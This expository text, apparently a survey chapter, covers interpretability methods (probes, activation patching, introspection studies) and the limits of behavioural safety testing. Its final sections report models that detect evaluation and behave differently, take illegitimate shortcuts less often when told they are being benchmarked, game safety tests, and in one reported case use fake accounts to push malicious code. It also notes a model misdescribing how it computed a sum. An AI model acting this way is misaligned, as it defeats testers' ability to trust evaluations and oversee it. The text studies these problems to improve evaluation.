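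The trained network might represent symmetry across many neurons, so that no single neuron shows it. Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They redrew each layer as its main patterns of joint activity, which looked only slightly more orderly. They also changed many weights together in random directions, and the bred network again changed in orderly ways while the trained one became distorted. These checks make a hidden symmetry unlikely, though what counts as orderly is still judged mainly by looking at the pictures.

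The cause of the difference is less certain. It may not be gradient descent, since an earlier study by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's own evolutionary method to reproduce a chosen picture, and the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on whether a search has a fixed target.

Further behavioural testing might distinguish the two skull networks, because they don't match on every possible input. Training compared them on a grid of 256 × 256 points, but they accept any coordinates, including those between grid points and beyond the edge of the picture. Beyond the edge, the bred network would probably continue to draw roughly symmetrical shapes, whereas nothing in the other network's training encouraged it to do so. Even on the grid, the match may not be exact, since Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues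 (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, describe the outputs of such pairs as nearly identical. But a slight difference in colour would show only that the networks differ, not which one handles the two sides of the skull together.

Changing the weights reveals how networks with the same outputs differ inside. If one small change alters both eye sockets in a network's image together, the sockets depend on something in common. Evans proposed a similar test for human speakers.

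Internal organization may also affect how a network learns. Sheppard and colleagues trained networks with an added penalty for irregular internal patterns. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular internals. With the penalty, a transformer learning division modulo 97 needed about a twelfth as many training steps to reach 99% accuracy on problems not used in training than without it. That count excludes the work of training the second network that supplies the penalty. The experiment also compares two ways of training, so it doesn't show that a finished network with regular internals would learn its next task faster than an irregular one with the same outputs.

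Kumar and colleagues think that large language models may have the same kind of disorganization as the trained skull network. When they asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it answered 9 in all three trials, but when they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. They take this as a sign that the model had no single procedure for addition. GPT-4 gets such sums right whatever the objects are. It may have acquired one general procedure or several separate ones that are now all accurate, and its answers would be the same either way.

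## Measurements and interventions inside the model

Researchers who have a network's weights can record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text. They can also change an activation partway through and see how this affects the output. These methods let them check whether a network that behaves as if it groups words into phrases does so internally.

### Reading information off activations

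A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher might run a model on thousands of sentences, record its activations at each subject, label the subjects as singular or plural, and train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier also succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about grammatical number. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles, sentence length and many other properties, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

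In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning used a probe to look for whole dependency trees. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", the subject "keys" is one link away from the verb "rust", although it comes four words earlier. "Cabinet" is right next to "rust" in the string but two links away in the tree, because the path between them runs through "keys". Hewitt and Manning searched for a matrix B that turns differences between activations into distances in the tree:

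squared length of B(h₁ − h₂) ≈ number of links between word 1 and word 2

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two words, and the same B has to work for every pair of words in every sentence. For BERT and an older recurrent network, the resulting distances reproduced much of the linguists' trees on new sentences. The method did far worse on a network with random weights. A dependency tree differs from a nest of constituents but implies one, since "keys" and all the words that depend on it, directly or indirectly, form a group.

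A successful probe can mislead, because a flexible classifier with enough labelled examples may learn to parse sentences itself, even from activations that encode little more than the words. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed training the same probe on meaningless labels too. If it learns those equally well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

Even a very simple probe may find information that the network never uses. For example, a probe would find the unused distinction between odd and even numerals in the machine that tracked remainders on division by six. A network could likewise have tree-shaped activations but choose its verbs without using them.

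### A direction for grammaticality

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, chose a probe with almost no capacity to learn grammar on its own. It is called a mass-mean probe, and it needs only two averages:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

g(x) = σ(θ · x)

μ₁ is the average activation for grammatical sentences, μ₀ is the average for ungrammatical ones, and x is the activation for a new sentence. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and it converts zero to 0.5. The probe therefore classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ · x is positive. Suppose that activations had only two entries and that the averages were (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Then θ would be (2, 4), and a sentence at (3, −1) would count as grammatical because 2 × 3 + 4 × (−1) = 2.

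Li and Kim usually took x from the last layer at the sentence's final punctuation mark. They subtracted the average activation for that token so that the probe could not succeed just by recognizing the token. They tested 25 models, none of them chatbots, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

In their first experiment, they calculated θ from example sentences in linguistics publications and applied it to BLiMP's 67 grammar tests. They counted a test as a success if the probe reliably beat probes with shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% for the smallest model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. This standard is lenient, and even in the five models with the strongest results, successful probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy on English, where guessing would give 50%.

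Grammatical sentences also tend to be more probable and to make more sense, so the probe might have detected one of those properties instead. Li and Kim tried to rule this out in several ways:

| Alternative explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The probe detects string probability | Calculate θ from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones | Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model |
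| The probe detects plausible meaning | Test it on sentences that are all implausible | Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average |
| The probe detects oddness in general | Remove from θ whatever it shares with probes for plausibility, truth and similar properties | Almost no change |
| The probe detects differences unrelated to the error | Apply the method just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical | No signal beyond noise |

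The third check takes the grammaticality probe's direction θ and subtracts the part it shares with another direction φ, such as the one for plausibility. The new direction, θ − [(θ · φ)/(φ · φ)] φ, has no component along φ. When Li and Kim instead removed what θ shared with other grammaticality probes, accuracy dropped to chance, which confirms that the subtraction can remove a shared signal when there is one.

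A probe built from one BLiMP test also often worked on tests of unrelated grammatical phenomena, and leaving out all the related pairs of tests lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average. Accuracy was still 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, so the signal is partly specific to the type of error. Probes built from English sentences worked on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin to varying degrees. In the Llama models, they succeeded nearly as often as probes built from the target language, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they succeeded much less often.

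These results matter for the dispute over string probabilities, because the probe judges one sentence at a time and doesn't simply track probability. They provide much less evidence about phrases. Li and Kim did not change the activations to see whether the models' predictions depend on this direction, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet linked it to representations of syntactic structure. A network could place sentences on the correct side of the boundary by checking for nested constituents or by combining many word-order cues.

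### Changing an activation

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers can change that information and watch the output. The following pair comes from Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*:

- Source: "I know who the man liked", which a full stop can follow
- Base: "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him"

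In the source, "who" is a filler and the missing object is its gap. The intervention works as follows:

1. Run the model on the source and save its activation at one position in one layer, for example at "man". Call this activation s.
2. Run the model on the base as far as the same position and layer, where the activation is b.
3. Replace all or part of b with the corresponding part of s, and let the model finish its computation.
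4. Check whether the model now favours the full stop over "him".

Up to and including "man", the two sentences differ only in "who" and "that". If the prediction changes, the activation at "man" must carry information about the filler, and later parts of the network must use it. A probe could show that the activation carries this information, but not that the network uses it.

Replacing the whole activation is called activation patching. Boguraev and colleagues replaced only the part that lies along one direction a:

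new b = b + (s · a − b · a) a

Suppose a is (0.6, 0.8), b is (2, 1) and s is (4, 7). Then b · a is 2 and s · a is 8, so the intervention adds 6 times a to b, which gives (5.6, 5.8). The new activation matches the source along a and is otherwise unchanged. A training procedure called distributed alignment search finds a by adjusting it until the swap produces the source's continuation as reliably as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

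The size of the effect is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the swap shifts the odds. In an invented example, the base sentence gives "him" a probability of 0.20 and the full stop 0.02 before the swap, so "him" is ten times as likely. After the swap, "him" has 0.05 and the full stop 0.10, so the full stop is twice as likely. The odds have shifted by a factor of 10 × 2 = 20, so the effect is ln 20, or about 3.0.

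### Shared variables in different sentences

Boguraev and colleagues wanted to know whether one direction would work for different constructions. They used seven, including embedded questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked". They learned a direction from six of them and tested it on the seventh. They also varied whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"), which should not affect the sentence's structure. Their regression for a model with 1.4 billion parameters implies these average effects at two positions:

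| Test sentences | Effect at "the" | Effect at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar construction, same type of filler | 3.97 | 11.55 |
| Familiar construction, other type of filler | 2.55 | 7.09 |
| New construction, same type of filler | 2.45 | 10.83 |
| New construction, other type of filler | 1.83 | 6.77 |

An effect of 2.45 means the odds shifted by a factor of about 12. The direction had significantly less effect on sentences that tested subject-verb agreement. It also had little effect where the choice between a full stop and "him" depended on the verb, as with "ran" and "liked", so it doesn't just make full stops more likely.

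Two of the findings fit poorly with a purely structural account. Changing "who" to "what" weakened the effect at the verb more than changing the construction did. Directions learned from sentences with one clause also transferred unevenly to sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked up to "nurse", where no word has yet signalled a second clause, but lost most of their effect at "said" and recovered it only gradually by the last verb. One would expect better transfer if the network processed every clause with the same reusable procedure.

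*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) tested the learned directions on sentences with entirely new vocabulary and new templates. The directions largely failed, which suggests that the training had picked up features of the particular examples. Activation patching, which involves no training, gave consistent results on both sets of sentences and still showed a shared mechanism for fillers and gaps. In a model with one billion parameters, information about the filler reached the verb mainly through the same three attention heads in all seven constructions.

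Amplifying those heads improved or maintained the model's accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap tests and helped with subject-verb agreement when another noun came between the two. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads might track hierarchical dependencies more generally. But a head that only carried information over long distances could also help in both cases, and amplifying the heads did not noticeably improve accuracy on islands or on sentences with one clause embedded in the middle of another.

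They found no such shared mechanism for "any" and "ever". The parts of the network that mattered differed among the eight constructions they tested, such as sentences with "no" and sentences with "if". Accuracy scores could not have shown this. Earlier, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) found two distinct mechanisms for subject-verb agreement, depending on the sentence's syntactic structure.

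In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (August 2026) extended the method to 15 languages and four models. For instance, they learned a direction for singular and plural from English pairs like "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", then used it to change the verb in Italian or Bulgarian. They did the same for the gender of pronouns and for fillers and gaps. Directions learned from one language consistently affected other languages more than they affected the control sentences.

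Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammars. For each additional standard deviation of grammatical distance, the effect fell by 0.43 to 0.58 for number agreement, 0.32 to 0.50 for pronoun gender, and 0.54 to 1.04 for fillers and gaps. A fall of 0.5 reduces the shift in the odds by about 40%. A further test addressed Kumon and Yanaka's concern by applying the directions to verbs they had not been trained to change, such as "has" and "have". The effect held for number agreement. For fillers and gaps, the results pointed the same way but were mostly not statistically significant, so the evidence for a general mechanism across languages is weaker there.

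These experiments confirm that language models compute and use abstract grammatical variables, such as whether the subject is plural and whether a filler has yet to be matched with its gap. Minimal pairs could not establish this. But a model could compute such a variable without using a syntactic tree. In "The men near the cabinet are", the subject is also the first noun, so a network could set its plural variable by the linear rule "use the first noun", and the intervention would work equally well. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues caution that the method does not reveal the complete mechanism behind a variable.

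The templates in these studies have only one filler and one gap each. A better test of nesting would use a sentence with two fillers, one inside the other, such as "I know who the man who the dog chased liked". The inner "who" belongs with "chased" and the outer one with "liked". If removing only the inner filler changed the model's prediction after "chased" but not the one after "liked", that would be evidence that the model keeps the two clauses separate.

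### When a model describes its own method

A model can describe its own procedure wrongly even when its answer is right. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, documents a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chatbot model, added 36 and 59. The researchers built a substitute for parts of the network from components that are easier to interpret, then traced how these components influenced one another.

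The model used two parallel paths to add two numbers ending in 6 and 9. One path estimated that the sum was in the low nineties, and the other computed that its last digit was 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. Someone who had only the model's answer and explanation would have attributed the wrong algorithm to it. The explanation probably came from the many descriptions of addition in its training text.

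Other self-reports do seem to draw on the process they describe. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau trained models to make choices for invented customers. One customer, Gregor Samsa, might be shopping for a washing machine, with hidden weights on noise, price and three other attributes. The training examples contained his choices but never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute.

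One study compared a model's stated weights with the weights inferred from its choices. Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter model already chose well, since its inferred weights correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82. But its stated weights correlated with the inferred weights at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had become good at reporting its preferences without being trained to report them.

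To find out what had changed, the researchers created 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one gave accurate reports. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each component of the newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured the similarity of the two patterns. A similarity of 1 means identical proportions, and 0 means no relation. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36.

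A causal test supported this. The researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and then gave the model the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the full effect. In these models, choosing and reporting seem to rely partly on the same components.

The scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues also point out that a model with low similarity might still report accurately by unrelated means. They studied simple numerical preferences, and it is not known whether the result extends to grammar. The existing evidence on grammar is discouraging. They cite a 2025 study by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald in which a model's advantage in reporting its own grammatical knowledge mostly reflected how similar models are to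 each other.

### Predicting answers to unfamiliar inputs

A correct internal explanation should help predict how the model behaves on new kinds of input. Ordinary test scores often don't predict this. For example, 100 copies of BERT scored almost the same on one test but very differently on another.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which of a model's answers would be wrong. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lies between two amounts. Earlier interventions had located two variables inside a model doing this task: whether the price is above the lower amount and whether it is below the upper one.

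The researchers used these variables in a method they call counterfactual simulation. They record a variable's activation while the model processes a new question, then insert it while the model processes older questions that it answers correctly. If the answers change as the algorithm requires, the model has probably computed the variable properly, and the method predicts a correct answer to the new question. Otherwise it predicts an error.

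The table compares this method with two others on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Familiar questions in dollars | Questions in another currency format |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its output | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| A probe on the last token of the question | 0.955 | 0.627 |
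| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe did best on familiar questions. When the currency format changed, for example from a dollar sign to a lira sign, the probe became almost useless, while counterfactual simulation performed almost as well as before. The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91% with the new format and to 80% when the questions contained typing errors. No one could have predicted either drop, or identified the wrong answers, from the original score of 96%.

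Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings that Huang and colleagues tried. It had no clear advantage over the model's confidence on a broad multiple-choice exam, where the researchers knew little about how the model reached its answers. Success therefore depended on already having a good account of the mechanism, and nobody has a comparably complete account for nested phrases.

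In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same result for every string in the training data. The first accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The second also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string "())(" satisfies the first rule but breaks the second at its third symbol.

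All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings like "())(", many clearly followed one rule or the other, and a small group accepted or rejected a string according to its first symbol. The standard test score therefore gave almost no information about how a network would classify these strings.

The networks' attention patterns helped predict which rule they would apply to unfamiliar strings. In some networks, certain attention heads distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Networks whose heads did this on familiar strings usually applied the stricter rule to unfamiliar ones. Predictions were more accurate when they used attention patterns as well as a network's depth and training settings. Li and colleagues similarly found that, in 79 networks trained to form English questions, a hierarchical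 attention pattern predicted use of the hierarchical rule.

The heads did not necessarily carry out the rule they predicted. When Li and colleagues switched them off, they found that some had been working against the stricter rule. In the networks trained on questions, switching off the heads did not change the answers to unfamiliar questions. The researchers compare this to genetics, where an inherited trait such as red hair can help predict a person's response to painkillers without causing it.

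Li and colleagues predicted something different from Huang and colleagues, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that causally relevant features are the most reliable predictors. Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers from one model, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule a network would follow by comparing it with many others trained on the same task. The latter approach needs many networks to establish the correlation, and nobody can train hundreds of copies of a leading language model for this purpose.

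The bracket task also requires less than the word "nested" suggests. With only one type of bracket, a network can apply the stricter rule by keeping a running count and rejecting the string if the count ever falls below zero, without representing which bracket belongs with which. The experiment shows that internal patterns can predict how a network generalizes, but a network that follows the stricter rule may have no internal structure resembling a tree.

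### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More than one explanation of a model can pass internal tests. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One of their tasks was exclusive or, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. One algorithm for this task checks that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another checks whether only the first is on and whether only the second is on, and outputs yes if either check succeeds. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

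Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations of a network's behaviour in two ways, and both produced multiple answers. First, they looked for parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, then tried to interpret those parts. Different parts could each reproduce the full behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. Second, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for activations that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables should. Several algorithms passed this test on the same network, and one algorithm could match several sets of activations.

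The tests did not narrow the possible higher-level descriptions of the computation to one, even though the weights and the computation itself are known. This is a version of Quine's problem with equivalent grammars, but here, as in the dispute over the modular-addition networks, it arises even with evidence from inside the system.

One possible response, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is to accept several explanations as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues against the general assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism, and the best description of a network may likewise depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs, understand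 how it generalizes or detect deception.

This answer works well when the competing descriptions differ in their level of detail. Descriptions in terms of grammatical variables and attention heads can both be true of the same network. The answer is less helpful when two descriptions at the same level contradict each other, such as "the network finds the subject by its place in a tree" and "the network takes the first noun as the subject". Calling both useful would not help anyone predict which verb the network will produce when the first noun isn't the subject.

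In such cases, researchers can test the rival explanations on new inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a machine translation system that might use a person's profession as a stand-in for gender or might use gender directly. Both explanations are reproducible, and researchers can decide between them only by testing their different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Similarly, when two candidate locations for a variable pass the intervention tests about equally well, Huang and colleagues propose choosing the one that better predicts when the model's answers are correct. They found some locations where interventions had strong effects but which predicted correctness poorly.

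Both proposals work only if someone has thought of the competing explanation. Méloux and colleagues could search systematically because their networks were tiny. No one can list every candidate explanation for a model with billions of weights, so an explanation that has passed all its tests may have alternatives nobody has considered.

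## When matching outputs are enough for the purpose

Many uses of a language model don't depend on which explanation of its internals is true. A company that wants a program to correct verb agreement in business letters needs the right verb forms. A network that makes every verb agree with the first noun would work if that rule gave the right form in every sentence of the letters. How closely outputs must match, and on which inputs, depends on what someone wants to conclude from the match.

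### Performance on inputs like those tested

Suppose the company draws 3,000 sentences at random from its letters, and the model handles all of them correctly. If the model's true failure rate is p, it passes one trial with probability 1 − p and 3,000 independent trials with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. With 95% confidence, the company can rule out any failure rate that would make this probability less than 5%. The borderline case is:

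(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

With no failures in 3,000 trials, the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A single failure would raise that limit to about 0.16%. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's internals, so it would be the same for a lookup table.

Predicting a network's future performance from its test results assumes that future sentences come from the same source as the tested ones. A network that moves the first auxiliary verb to form a question could pass 3,000 trials on simple questions and still fail whenever the subject contains its own auxiliary. If such questions made up 5% of another company's letters, the network would fail about 5% of the time there.

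The trials must also be independent. Running 500 sentences six times each gives 3,000 results, but if the model always treats a given sentence the same way, the 2,500 repeats add no information. The limit is then about 0.6%.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition and rewording matter in practice. They wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the logic. Each model answered every prompt six times.

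The usual score is the share of correct answers. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each. Suppose a model answers each prompt six times and makes one mistake, on the fourth prompt. Its usual score is 23/24, or 96%. Only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of its six answers to the fourth prompt avoid the mistake, so its stricter score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%.

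| Model | Single answers right | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on single answers but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Some of this drop is expected, because a single wrong answer out of sixteen counts as a failure on the strict measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, its strict score would have been only about 70%. It did better because its errors were concentrated on the same few prompts. Repeating a question therefore reveals almost nothing, but asking a variant of it might reveal more.

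Success on one prompt was also a poor guide to success on its variants. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three prompts only 11 times in total. "Inputs like those tested" must therefore mean inputs from the same source, not inputs that look similar to a person. How hard people find a task is also an unreliable guide to how models will do, since the types of task people found hardest tended to be among the easiest for the models.

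These scores don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed. They also don't show that models are less consistent than people. Individual people got 90.8% of the original prompts right, but they answered each prompt only once and never saw the variants.

A large random sample of outputs is enough for a user whose inputs will keep coming from the same source. If the source changes, evidence about the model's internals can sometimes predict which answers will be wrong, as it did for prices in an unfamiliar currency format.

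### Evidence about human language

Researchers who use a language model to study human language want to draw conclusions about people from the model's outputs. Piantadosi does this by treating the trained model as a theory of human language. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more modest alternative called the Proxy View. On this view, current models are not good theories of human language, but their success can be evidence for another theory that is.

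The other theory would say that children learn language without strong inborn expectations about grammar. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition object that children master some patterns from too little evidence for that to be possible. It is hard to work out directly what a hypothetical learner would acquire from the speech a child hears, and this is where a model could help:

1. The model also lacks strong built-in expectations about grammar.
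2. Researchers train it on about as much text as a child hears, then test it with minimal pairs.
3. If it clearly prefers the grammatical sentences, the pattern may be learnable without such expectations.
4. That is some reason to think that the hypothetical learner would acquire the pattern too.

Outputs are enough for the test in step 2. Ziv and colleagues accept that a model's preference could count as evidence even if it came from a flawed approximation of the grammatical pattern. The move to step 4 requires more than outputs, because it depends on how closely the model resembles the hypothetical learner. Ziv and colleagues complain that supporters of the Proxy View have not described that learner in enough detail for anyone to judge the resemblance.

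They applied this reasoning to eight models. The smallest training set had 8.6 million tokens, or about ten months of a child's experience at 30,000 words a day. The largest had about 9 trillion, or more than 800,000 years' worth, so success by that model, as with GPT-3, would be weak evidence about children. Although their scoring counted even a slight preference as a success, they concluded that, for the patterns they considered, current models provide no support for the Proxy View. This does not refute the view, since the hypothetical learner might learn more from the same text than these networks do.

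Ziv and colleagues discuss a second use of models, comparing how easily they learn patterns that occur in the world's languages with how easily they learn patterns that occur in none. If a model without grammatical expectations learned the real patterns more easily, a theory that assumes no such expectations might explain why languages have those patterns. This comparison also needs only outputs, provided that researchers control the training.

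In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue that matching human behaviour is never enough on its own to make a model an explanation of human thought, whether in language, reasoning or number. This is partly because the match depends on a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which property of the model corresponds to which measurement of people. A common one is that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal. A model might match people well under one linking hypothesis and badly under another. Larger models, for instance, are generally better at predicting text than smaller ones but don't necessarily predict reading times better.

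According to Shah and colleagues, a match in a single model is at most a "proof of possibility". They recommend comparing models that differ in design, size or training to find out which features the match depends on. If networks with and without a component fit the human data equally well, the component isn't necessary for the fit. Such comparisons can identify which design features affect the fit from outputs alone, but they don't reveal the algorithm that training produced.

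The evidence a researcher needs therefore varies with the claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A word's surprisal in a model predicts how long people take to read it | The model's outputs and people's reading times |
| A network without built-in grammar can learn to prefer grammatical sentences from a certain text | The network's outputs, design and training text |
| Such a network can learn to represent nested phrases from that text | The same, plus evidence that it represents them |
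| Children learn the pattern in the way the network does | Evidence about how the network learns and evidence about how children do |

The second claim matters in the debate about inborn grammar. If someone argues that no learner without built-in grammar could acquire a preference from a certain amount of text, a single network that does so refutes the argument, whatever algorithm it uses. But the debate is often about the rule behind the preference, and then the third claim matters instead.

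### Judging whether a system is safe

People could judge a system's safety without knowing its algorithm if they knew what it would do with every input it will ever receive. In practice, they can test only a limited number of inputs and have to infer how it will behave on the rest.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyses this inference mathematically. A system is aligned, roughly, if it acts in accordance with the goals and standards that people intended for it. The analysis uses four definitions:

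- An evaluation regime is a test procedure that lets testers observe a finite set of interactions with the system.
- An alignment hypothesis specifies how the system behaves in every possible interaction, including those outside the test.
- A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries information about the test. The signal could be the format of a prompt, and the system need not understand what it means.
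- Normative indistinguishability occurs when different alignment hypotheses give every possible set of test results the same probability.

The main theorem assumes that testers observe only finitely many interactions, that the possible systems include some whose behaviour depends on the signal, and that at least two hypotheses agree about everything in the test but disagree about something outside it. Testers therefore cannot tell from the test which of those hypotheses is true.

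The proof starts from the probability of a test transcript, which is the product of the probabilities of the tester's and the system's successive moves, averaged over the signals the system might receive. The system's moves have the same probabilities under both hypotheses throughout the test, so each transcript also has the same probability under both.

The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption. Even without evaluation awareness, testing couldn't distinguish two hypotheses that agree on every test, much as Moore's 1956 result implies for finite-state machines. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely the unsafe hypothesis is, and ordinary training might rarely produce systems that fit it. Researchers have deliberately trained models to behave differently outside tests, which shows that such models are possible but not how often they arise unintentionally.

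Evaluation awareness matters because it gives a specific reason why behaviour might change after testing. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. In the tests, the safe bridge always has guardrails. Outside them, it has guardrails only half the time. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Each agent made 100,000 attempts in each setting:

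| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The test results give a very good estimate of how often each agent fails with guardrails in place. Millions more attempts with guardrails would make that estimate more precise but would not reveal the shortcut.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and ordinary use:

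V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any action or set of actions. I is the information that the system's observations carry about which setting it is in, measured in units based on natural logarithms. If I is 0.005, V is at most 0.1, so an action with a probability of 1% in tests could have a probability of up to 11% in use. If the two settings look alike to the system, I is zero and its behaviour cannot differ between them, so the failure-rate calculation also applies to ordinary use. A practical goal for testers is therefore to make tests as similar to real use as they can.

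### When a model suspects a test

Current models often consider the possibility that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) describes a research lab's findings that Chinese models rose from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

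A model that considers whether it is being tested may dismiss the idea, or may behave the same either way. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) therefore distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 and, in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, found evidence suggesting that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

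*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured such a change in another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, on a task where models often take an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one added line and one task.

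If behaviour does depend on suspicion, the failure-rate calculation gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose a model has no failures in 3,000 safety tests, but in 96% of them it considers that it may be under evaluation. That leaves 120 runs in which it doesn't. If only those runs resemble ordinary use, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use rises from 0.1% to about 2.5%. Even that figure assumes the 120 runs are a fair sample of ordinary use and the model had no unstated suspicions in them.

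A model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes improvements harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in safety tests. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized the tests. Only better training would lead us to expect better behaviour in ordinary use too.

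### The case for testing behaviour

Behavioural tests are still needed because a language model affects the world through its outputs, such as answers to users or commands to other software, and the tests observe those outputs directly. An internal measurement is relevant to safety only if someone can connect it to what the system does.

Tests can also establish danger more firmly than safety. If a model gives harmful instructions in one realistic test, it is unsafe in at least that situation, and showing this requires no theory of its internals. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests are indispensable for finding failures, and the theorem limits only what people can conclude when a system passes.

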